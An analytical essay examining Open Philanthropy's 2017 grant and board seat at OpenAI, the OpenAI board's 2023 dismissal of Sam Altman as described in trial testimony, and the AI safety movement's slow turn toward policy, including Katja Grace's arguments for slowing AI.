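In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the AI safety movement's largest funder, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to gain

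OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), general support would probably do some good, but the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

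Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It expected such organisations to be very important because they could employ safety researchers, leading laboratories could give safety research legitimacy by taking it seriously, and the laboratories would help shape policy if transformative AI came close. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn about the field and meet its best researchers.

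The published case for the grant never discusses the possibility that the money would help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner, which is now a common complaint. Karnofsky had warned in 2016, in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. But one example he gave was that publicity about the risks might lead to misleading news stories and then to premature regulation.

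The write-up ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also discloses that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Dario and Daniela Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

### The argument from conflict of interest

In 2024 a critic on LessWrong argued that the grant discredited the people behind it. The argument had three premises:

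1. OpenAI is not giving safety enough priority over making its systems more capable.
2. This was the likely outcome all along. Companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power, so a funder should distrust altruistic promises that will later become expensive to keep and that nobody can enforce.
3. People who face no consequences for terrible decisions have nothing at stake when they make them.

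The critic named Karnofsky and Christiano, quoted the disclosure, and concluded that objective outsiders might need to re-examine every major decision these people had played a part in.

None of the three premises is about a conflict of interest, so the argument needs two more. The first is that someone with influence over the grant had a personal reason to favour OpenAI, which the disclosure establishes. The second is that this reason changed the decision, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

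The original premises have problems too. One defender replied that the grant could still have been good even if OpenAI was bad, because its purpose was to influence OpenAI rather than to speed it up. The second premise relies partly on hindsight, since OpenAI had no shareholders in 2017 and adopted a limited-profit structure only in 2019.

Another reader pointed out that if the outcome was obvious, some people should have said so in 2017. This reader was new to the field then and recalled not trying hard to form an independent view because they assumed that respected, more experienced members knew better. This fits critics' description of deference, although a recollection seven years later is weak evidence.

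Open Philanthropy's staff had heard and considered at least one criticism of OpenAI. They listed among their sources "Should AI Be Open?", an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex that questioned OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI widely. Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI about this at first, but that OpenAI's more recent statements had removed any clear disagreement. The criticism was about openness rather than how money would affect a nonprofit.

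Readers also argued about the third premise. One thought that punishing people for mistakes teaches them to hide the next one, and recommended the blameless reviews that hospitals, airlines and software companies use after accidents. Another replied that such reviews work when the head of an organisation investigates people who answer to him, and asked who Karnofsky and Christiano answered to. Nobody on the thread named a person or body with authority over them.

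### Early influence and other money

In the January 2023 podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether some of Open Philanthropy's giving might do more harm than good, and mentioned this grant. Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also thought the grant had to be judged separately from OpenAI, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

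Karnofsky didn't say which decisions the seat had changed. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, gave only a little more detail. The commenter wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. The commenter was unsure how much anyone could legally say in public.

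The same commenter put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without the grant at effectively zero. This is true but irrelevant, because OpenAI had started more than a year before the grant. The commenter also made a more useful guess, that with less money OpenAI would have raised its next funds and created its for-profit arm before 2019. If so, the grant may have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for longer.

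Estimates of how much the grant mattered depend on whether it is compared with OpenAI's pledged funding or with its spending. The $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's first backers had pledged. But the 2024 critic cited a figure of $7.9 million for OpenAI's cloud computing in 2017, reportedly a quarter of its expenses. That puts total spending at about $32 million, so Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year could have covered nearly a third of it. The grant's importance therefore depends more on how quickly OpenAI could draw on the pledges than on their size.

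Another commenter compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each attempt at an impressive result costs $1 million and succeeds 1% of the time. The grant would pay for 30 attempts, giving a laboratory with no other money about a 26% chance of at least one success. If the laboratory could already afford 100 attempts, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had the full billion, it would be almost certain to succeed without the grant. Someone who had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company, thought this was a bad analogy. In that person's experience, research laboratories raise money on an exciting story and small milestones, so they don't need one spectacular result before the cash runs out.

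OpenAI had other funding, which makes the grant look less harmful but also less useful. According to one comment, Altman's attitude at the time was roughly that he would love Open Philanthropy to join in, and no worries if it didn't. A funder in that position can offer advice but has little power to insist on anything, because the laboratory can manage without it. A full defense of the grant requires believing that the money was too small to speed up OpenAI and that the board seat still gave real influence. Both could be true, since a board member has a vote regardless of the size of the donation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, for instance, it used powers that didn't depend on anyone's donation.

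Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, in which it would assess whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk and whether the partnership was helping. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched for the deeper review and found nothing. Magnuson also found no later grants to OpenAI and inferred that the funder had been disappointed. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, offered the simpler explanation that OpenAI had much better sources of money after 2019. Staff may have done the review privately, but without a published version, outsiders have only Karnofsky's word and the recollections of people who spoke to him.

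### What the disclosure cures

The disclosure is good evidence against any charge of concealment. Open Philanthropy published the awkward facts itself, in plain language, alongside the announcement, and most of what critics now say about the relationships comes from those two sentences. One forum commenter reported that the funder later changed its policy on disclosing relationships publicly. If so, outsiders may know less about similar ties behind its more recent grants.

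But the public learned of the ties only after Open Philanthropy had recommended the grant, too late to affect the decision. Karnofsky's colleagues and the donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, could have changed it, but the write-up doesn't describe what any of them did about the conflict. It doesn't mention anyone recusing themselves, or anyone without ties to OpenAI reviewing the case for the grant. The grant investigator reviewed the text but didn't write it, and OpenAI staff also reviewed it before publication.

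The ties also affected the advice. Open Philanthropy judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its description, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Readers who are told of such ties know to discount the advice, but not by how much. In the coin-jar experiment described earlier, people who were told of an adviser's incentive discounted the advice too little.

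The advisers were right that OpenAI and DeepMind would be leading laboratories, and an expert with no friends at either might well have named the same two. Google owned DeepMind, so a charity could hardly have bought a seat on its board with a grant. A funder who shared Open Philanthropy's strategy but had no personal ties to either laboratory might therefore have chosen OpenAI too.

A grantmaker with no personal ties to OpenAI might have disagreed with the more subjective judgments, such as that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned with us", because it is hard to assess the sincerity of a housemate's employers. Such a grantmaker might also have bargained harder. When OpenAI adopted its limited-profit structure, Magnuson wondered what terms covered a grant that Open Philanthropy had made to a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant doesn't mention any, although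 a private agreement may have included some. If there were none, inexperience explains the omission as well as friendship does, because an experienced lawyer would probably have asked what would happen to the money and the board seat if OpenAI changed its legal form.

The personal stakes in 2017 were love, friendship and, for the two advisers, their employer's income. OpenAI was a nonprofit, so nobody could own shares in it. The financial stakes came later, after both Amodeis had become vice-presidents at OpenAI and then left to start Anthropic. Karnofsky has since said that he has a financial interest in both companies through his wife. That interest can't have motivated him in 2017 unless he foresaw it, though critics sometimes cite it as a motive for the grant.

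### How soon Open Philanthropy expected transformative AI

Whether urgency explains the grant depends partly on how soon the funder thought transformative AI might arrive. Before the decision, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. Spread evenly, a 10% chance over 20 years is 0.5% a year, or 1.5% over the three years of the grant. Although he meant 10% as a minimum, this is still far from believing that there was no time for ordinary care.

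A modest chance of transformative AI arriving soon can still be the main reason for a large grant. Suppose, as an invented example, that money does twenty times as much good if transformative AI arrives within 20 years as it does if AI arrives later. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the early case contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units of expected good, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. About 69% of the expected value then comes from a case the funder thinks is unlikely.

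Open Philanthropy explained the grant's large size by saying that AI risk would matter disproportionately if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would then probably be extraordinarily important. Karnofsky had said that without his 10% estimate he would not have given AI such a high priority. So the possibility that transformative AI would come soon was probably one reason for the grant, or at least for its size.

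Yudkowsky thinks the funder's real mistake was to expect AI too late. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted in December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) invited insiders to refute his view that two bad estimates had guided Open Philanthropy's funding. These were that AI as capable as people was probably about 30 years away, as a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra had suggested, and that the chance of ruin was under 10%. The funder had also allowed for earlier dates, but he compared this to an expert in an expensive suit telling passengers on a sinking ship that there is a 10% chance of it going down within the week.

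A researcher with some inside knowledge of Open Philanthropy agreed that around 2020 its view, insofar as it had a single view, was roughly 30 years and 10%. But the researcher thought the forecasts made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to act on scenarios where AI comes early, which are easier to influence. Another participant cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement as proof that Open Philanthropy had planned for early AI, and said the funder would have made very different grants if it had assumed that AI was more than 30 years off.

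Someone recalled a confidential 2018 talk at which about two people close to Open Philanthropy said they wanted to take early dates for advanced AI seriously. They asked for secrecy because they feared that others would hear that AI was important but miss the risk. If this account is accurate, people around Open Philanthropy may have been more worried in private than its publications suggest. But the talk came a year after the grant, and most of the debate concerns beliefs around 2020.

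Urgency is a weak explanation for how Open Philanthropy made the grant, on the evidence from 2016 and 2017. Its staff visited OpenAI, met OpenAI's leaders and talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations. They made a three-year commitment with reviews along the way. The obvious missing precaution was an assessment by somebody with no ties to OpenAI. This might have taken a few weeks, and no public document cites a deadline as the reason it wasn't done. Urgency is an even weaker explanation if Yudkowsky is right that Open Philanthropy expected AI to be decades away.

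### When friends, experts and grantees are the same people

Insularity and conflict of interest are hard to separate here because the same relationships are evidence of both. In 2016 Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the three technical advisers he had talked to most about when advanced AI might be developed. He called them close friends whom he had met through effective altruism and through GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. He admitted that they were junior, that they weren't representative of AI researchers in general, and that it was risky to rely on them too heavily. He relied on them anyway because he had access to no other discussions as detailed.

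The usual remedy is to ask outside experts, and Karnofsky had once insisted on it. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that until about 2012 he had been sceptical of MIRI largely because nobody with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that the experts had good objections and weren't bothering to state them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in AI gave him the impression that their colleagues had not thought about the subject. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but it got a good deal of praise, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. By early 2015 he had concluded that no established field held the relevant expertise. He resolved to give more weight to arguments that effective altruists took seriously, and less to the absence of expert support.

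His change of view was a reasonable response to what he had seen, and a closed-minded person would not have made it. But it also removed a safeguard, because a funder who believes that no outside field has the expertise can consult only the people already working on the problem, and in 2017 some of those people worked for the applicant. Open Philanthropy listed its "informal relationships" with OpenAI's staff among the things that would help the two organisations communicate, whereas an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy would treat those relationships as a hazard.

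Insularity would lead Open Philanthropy to favour everyone in the circle, while a conflict of interest would lead it to favour the organisation where the housemates worked. MIRI belonged to the wider circle, and a participant in the 2025 debate recalled that Open Philanthropy had considered giving it between $500,000 and $1.5 million and had chosen the lower figure to avoid sending too strong a signal. OpenAI received sixty times as much. The difference seems to support the conflict of interest explanation, but Open Philanthropy also had a respectable reason for it, since it expected a leading laboratory to have far more influence than a group that only studied the risks.

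A better test would be to look at what advisers from the same circle with no stake in OpenAI recommended. If they were equally keen, insularity alone could explain the grant, and excluding the housemates from the discussion would have changed nothing. If they had doubts that the OpenAI employees didn't share, the conflict of interest would look much more important. Open Philanthropy's notes from 2016 and 2017 may record their views. The public evidence slightly favours insularity, because Karnofsky relied just as heavily on his friends to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, and they had less obvious reason to favour OpenAI on that question.

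The family tie caused one problem whether or not it biased anyone. Karnofsky later gave up his board seat, citing the potential conflict created when his wife helped to launch Anthropic. He told Patel that the seat had only ever been for a few years, so he might have left soon anyway. But Open Philanthropy had mainly wanted influence on the board from the grant, and a director with no relatives in the industry would not have had to leave for that reason.

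## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent could dismiss the company's chief executive without the consent of investors or staff. On Friday 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back. The five explanations mostly concern how the directors handled the dismissal, rather than whether Altman deserved it.

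Much of the evidence is sworn testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and lawyers for both sides questioned most of the people involved. The jury rejected his lawsuit, as Tabios (2026) reported in May 2026 in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the board handled the dismissal well.

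### Six directors and three empty seats

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three of them left during the year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Musk's companies. Their seats were still empty in November.

Three of the six remaining directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who had joined the board in 2018. Open Philanthropy no longer held the seat that came with its 2017 grant, but Toner had once worked there. McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures' British charity.

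A run of departures made the dismissal possible by shrinking the board from nine members to six. If a simple majority was enough, the number of votes needed fell from five to four. Sutskever and the three outside directors had four. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it hadn't been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

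Altman's opponents held four of the board's six seats, but new appointments could have ended their majority. If the board had added one director loyal to Altman, they would still have had four votes out of seven, but if it had added two, they would have had only four out of eight. They would also have lost their majority if a loyal director had replaced Toner, and people were already discussing her removal. In October she had published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He and Altman discussed asking her to leave, and at one point Sutskever supported it. Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported testimony that Altman had told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied saying so.

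So the directors may have had a deadline unrelated to when advanced AI would arrive. This is an inference from the numbers, though, and Sutskever gave a different reason for the rush.

### What the directors checked

According to Toner, the process began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. The outside directors already had complaints. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She also thought Altman had not been fully candid about his interest in an OpenAI start-up fund. McCauley described repeated crises and resistance to oversight. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

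The outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he thought D'Angelo was probably the one who wanted screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, and wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo about Altman came from one person, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also relied on her for events he hadn't witnessed, and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through several of them with him:

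- The memo claimed that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He didn't ask Lightcap about it.
- A claim about why Brockman had left an earlier employer also came from Murati. Sutskever didn't check it with Brockman.
- The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of sending a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through that board. He had believed at the time that he did know.
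- The memo suggested that the directors talk to certain employees. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had done so, and recalled no discussion of it.

"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge should be the start of an investigation. This doesn't show that Murati was wrong, and she testified under oath that Altman had said opposite things to different people and had sometimes deceived her. But directors who read the 52 pages of evidence could easily have thought it came from many sources when most of it came from one.

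Toner confirmed at the trial that the board also hadn't heard Altman's or Brockman's side, hadn't pulled their personnel files, and had no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers. Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he was off the board, with no reason given (Lopatto, 2026). He resigned from the company soon afterwards.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, which says the board acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also says that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's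 *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

The review may not have been independent, because Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back. Zilis complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. But Toner's testimony independently supports the findings on procedure, and she had no reason to make her own board look careless.

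### Why the process was rushed

Eddy asked Sutskever whether the process leading to the removal had been correct, and he said it was rushed. When she asked why, he replied, "I think it was rushed because the board was inexperienced." He said he meant inexperienced "in board matters."

Sutskever's testimony is unusually direct evidence, because he took part in the dismissal and testified under oath that its haste was due to inexperience. His explanation didn't mention any belief about how soon dangerous AI would arrive.

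Asked why he hadn't spoken to any of the people named in the memo, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." That is different from deciding to skip the interviews because time was short. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped, since he had already been considering the removal for at least a year. An experienced employment lawyer or company director would probably have asked on the first day who else had seen the events described in the memo.

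The year Sutskever waited is weak evidence of how urgent he thought the danger was. He waited because he lacked the votes, and someone who expected catastrophe within a month would have had to wait for them too. But a year was plenty of time to learn how boards remove chief executives.

WilmerHale's summary is also evidence against urgency as the explanation for the board's haste. It states that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This concerns why the directors dismissed Altman rather than why they did it so quickly, but a board that wasn't worried about the pace of development is unlikely to have skipped interviews because of it. The finding is also compatible with Toner's account, since she complained that Altman had been dishonest with the board, not that a particular product was unsafe.

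McCauley's testimony contains the best evidence on the other side. She spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". Someone who expects the stakes to rise may be less willing to tolerate an unreliable chief executive for another year. That belief could help explain why the directors acted in 2023, but it is a poor explanation of why nobody interviewed Lightcap.

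Sutskever's opinion about inexperience deserves some scepticism. He gave it two years after the dismissal had failed, when it was easy to find fault with the process. He also gave it to the lawyer for a company that had an interest in making the old board look incompetent. He still owned OpenAI shares, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But in the same deposition he confirmed that he had accused Altman of persistent lying, which did not help OpenAI.

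Sutskever may not have been a good judge of his colleagues. By his own account, he dealt with Toner and McCauley infrequently in 2023. Blaming "the board" also spreads responsibility for omissions that were partly his. Inexperience can't mean that none of the directors knew how a board works, because D'Angelo ran a company and McCauley had been an OpenAI director for five years. Perhaps he meant that none of them had removed a popular founder from a company worth tens of billions of dollars. But very few directors anywhere have done that, and if that is the standard, the difficulty of the task explains as much as the people attempting it.

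It is therefore well established that the process was rushed. Toner's testimony and WilmerHale's findings support this, and Sutskever repeated at the trial that it "seemed rushed". Sutskever is the main source for the claim that inexperience caused the rush. His admissions that he didn't call particular people are stronger evidence than his general verdict, because they are specific and embarrass him.

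OpenAI's choice of new directors offers some indirect support for the weak governance explanation. In March 2024 it appointed a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of Instacart, and highlighted their governance experience. It also adopted new governance guidelines and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Those who chose the directors evidently thought the board needed such experience, although they also had investors to reassure. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced.

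### The case for secrecy

The directors could reply that they were being secretive, not careless, and had good reason to be. Sutskever said he kept the memo from Altman because, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Any employee the directors interviewed might have told Altman, and so might Microsoft.

Later events make this fear look reasonable. Altman was back within five days. McCauley testified that she and others heard reports, after the dismissal, of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If Altman could rally the company after losing his job, he could probably have blocked a vote before losing it. Standard advice about giving an executive a fair hearing assumes that he can't use the time to remove one of the directors judging him.

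But secrecy explains only some of the omissions. It is a good reason not to warn Altman, Brockman or Microsoft. It may also be a good reason not to interview junior staff or ask for personnel files, which someone would have had to fetch. However, Sutskever didn't say that he had weighed the risk of a leak from talking to the senior people named in the memo. If he had deliberately avoided them to protect the plan, this was the obvious moment to say so.

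Secrecy also stopped being useful on the Friday afternoon, when everyone knew that Altman had gone, and the directors still had to explain their decision. Murati, the interim chief executive they had appointed, pressed them for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to know which incidents lay behind the public statement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports his testimony that its wording "just didn't sort of suffice".

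The directors may have been protecting the people who had confided in them or following legal advice, and either would be understandable. But they could have foreseen that Microsoft and the staff would ask for reasons. A careful board can plan in secret and still have ready an explanation approved by its lawyers and a successor willing to defend the decision. Altman made a self-interested version of this point when, according to his testimony, he told the directors, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it" (Lopatto, 2026).

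### Whether any board could have won

Another defence is that the directors lacked power, not skill. They had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay largely in its employees, and hundreds of them threatened to quit. Many employees owned shares, and the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale that would have let them sell some of those shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

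Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, made the threat credible. Nadella offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who followed them, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Nadella testified that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology, one way or the other". He also assured the public that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power and sold products built on OpenAI's models. Zilis took the phrase to mean complete control and found it "terrifying".

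Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports that Nadella denied pressuring the board to restore Altman. He may never have made a demand, but he didn't need to, because Microsoft's offer to hire the staff as a group forced the directors to choose between giving way and overseeing an organisation that most of its researchers had left. Even an experienced nonprofit board would have lacked the money to match that offer.

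Murati's behaviour is the strongest evidence for this defence. She had supplied most of the complaints in the memo, and she still wanted Altman to remain chief executive. If those complaints hadn't persuaded her that he should go, a more detailed public statement might not have persuaded the rest of the staff either. She feared that the company would fall apart, which was a danger however good the case against him was.

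But Murati also objected to the procedure, testifying that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Nadella called the episode "amateur city". Both wanted Altman back, so they had a reason to blame the process, and neither can show that a better one would have changed their minds. Still, some employees might have accepted the decision if an outside investigator had reached the same conclusions first. The revolt also took several days to build, and during that time the directors had no public case that anyone could defend.

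The directors' lack of power also does not excuse their decision to act as though they had it. Sutskever said he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", which was a serious misjudgment of people he worked with every day. A director with experience of takeovers or founder disputes would probably have asked who owned shares, who would leave with Altman, and what Microsoft could offer them. If the answers had shown that the board couldn't win, the directors would have known this before dismissing him.

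Altman's critics on the board would then have had other options, such as recruiting independent directors to the empty seats, hiring an outside firm to investigate, or creating a confidential channel for staff complaints, as OpenAI did after WilmerHale's review. Altman could have resisted all of these, and they might have failed too, but the critics would have kept their seats and votes. Instead, Toner and McCauley left the board and Sutskever lost his seat, so D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had voted for the dismissal to remain a director.

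So the directors' lack of power best explains Altman's return, though their inexperience better explains why it surprised them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission, and shouldn't accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. His answers depended on facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. Even if he was right, he was defending the decision to dismiss Altman, not how the directors carried it out.

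### Shared outlook and personal stakes

Critics of effective altruism blamed the dismissal on directors who thought alike, but the evidence doesn't fit a plot among friends. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement, but their two votes weren't enough. The other two came from Sutskever, who started the process, and D'Angelo, neither of whom had comparable ties. Sutskever had also seen little of Toner and McCauley that year.

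A shared outlook may have mattered more after the vote. At a meeting that followed, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible, because a charity can conclude that its main project is doing harm, but it was a hard thing to tell people whose jobs and savings depended on the project. Sutskever said that at that point his own answer was "definitely 'No'". But he misjudged the staff as badly as anyone, so Toner's view of the mission can't be the whole reason the board failed to foresee the revolt.

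The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, under which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. He thought Toner was the most supportive of the directors and that none of the others opposed the idea. Toner described it as an option worth considering "among our set of difficult options". The talks were extremely brief and ended because of practical obstacles.

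OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that Toner was connected to the Amodeis through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, Daniela's husband. If the directors turned to Anthropic because they knew and trusted its leaders, that is a sign of insularity. But few other laboratories could have taken over OpenAI at two days' notice, and nobody has shown that Toner stood to gain from a merger. The merger discussion came after the dismissal, so it can't have caused the dismissal unless someone had planned the merger beforehand. Sutskever's account doesn't suggest that anyone had, and he didn't know which side had approached the other.

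Deference played an unusual part in the affair, because Sutskever deferred to a colleague who was complaining about a leader rather than to the leader himself. The outside directors did better when they asked for documents. They had also had trouble with Altman themselves, so they weren't relying only on Sutskever's word.

The dismissal is poor evidence for a financial conflict of interest. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026), and he put them at risk by voting to remove Altman. Self-interest more easily explains his change of mind, which helped to save the company. He testified that he wasn't worried about his shares that Saturday. At the trial, he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary" to stop OpenAI from being destroyed, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on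 OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). He had reason to support Altman's return whether he wanted to protect his shares or save OpenAI, so the reversal can't show which motive he acted on.

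## The late turn to public policy and public campaigning

Each earlier case depended on choices that a few identifiable people made on known dates. The movement's neglect of politics was an omission that involved hundreds of people and lasted well over a decade, so no minutes or testimony will show who decided on it. The best evidence is what people wrote to explain why they were working on something else.

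### Why politics looked hopeless

Yudkowsky (2008) gave an early explanation in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He contrasted "majoritarian" strategies, which need most voters, legislators or countries to act, with local ones, which a small group can carry out if it has the talent and money. He wrote that majoritarian campaigns take years of enormous effort and depend on luck and a public already willing to listen. He added that history books make them look easier than they are, because historians mostly write about the movements that had an impact. He told readers not to attempt such a campaign unless they would give their whole lives to it, and he thought local strategies were usually more plausible.

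In October 2013 he told Karnofsky that "civilization doesn't seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own". By "friendliness" he meant AI having goals that are good for people. He didn't particularly expect civilization to start handling it, so MIRI's mission, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), was to "just go do it" by finding people who could map the theoretical problems and raising money to pay them.

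Neither argument depends on when the danger will arrive. Yudkowsky based his 2008 argument on how hard and uncertain lifelong campaigns are, though a short deadline would strengthen it, since such a campaign would come too late for a danger ten years away. Karnofsky, who was much less pessimistic, worried instead in 2016 that publicity about the risks would lead to premature regulation.

The movement did not neglect policy entirely. Researchers at Bostrom's institute studied AI policy, and in 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown policy centre where Toner worked. But these groups mostly produced research and advice, and very few people in the movement lobbied for laws or asked the public to demand them.

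### Grace's answers

By 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had spent months asking people why they weren't trying to slow AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, listed their reasons and answered many of them. She noticed a double standard. People who would cheerfully spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence thought it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. Her answers included these:

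- To the claim that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, she replied that societies do it all the time. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone clones humans, and no explicit agreement between countries was necessary to bring that about.
- Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had warned that a push for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace answered that many of those researchers share the fear. The median respondent in a survey of them put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%.
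- Some people feared that ignorant regulators would write the wrong rules. She thought that clumsy rules usually slow an industry down, which is enough if slowness is the aim.
- Others said a huge effort might buy only a year or two. She replied that each extra year contains eight billion person-years, in which research continues, governments change and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020.

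Her answer about regulators is the weakest, because it works only for someone who wants AI development delayed in general. A badly written law could also slow safety research or push development to a less careful country. She based her claim that ordinary people are easy to persuade on her own experience, citing a make-up artist and a driver in Santiago who were already alarmed.

Grace was more rigorous about the "arms race" objection, which held that if careful developers slowed down, reckless ones would win. She modelled this as a game between two players, each of whom can build a powerful technology or hold back. A player who builds loses one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other. She then added a chance that any building at all destroys everyone, in which case each player loses ten units. The table gives a player's expected result.

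| Chance that building destroys everyone | Rival builds: build / hold back | Rival holds back: build / hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 / −10 | +9 / 0 |
| 50% | −6 / −10 | −1 / 0 |
| 100% | −11 / −10 | −11 / 0 |

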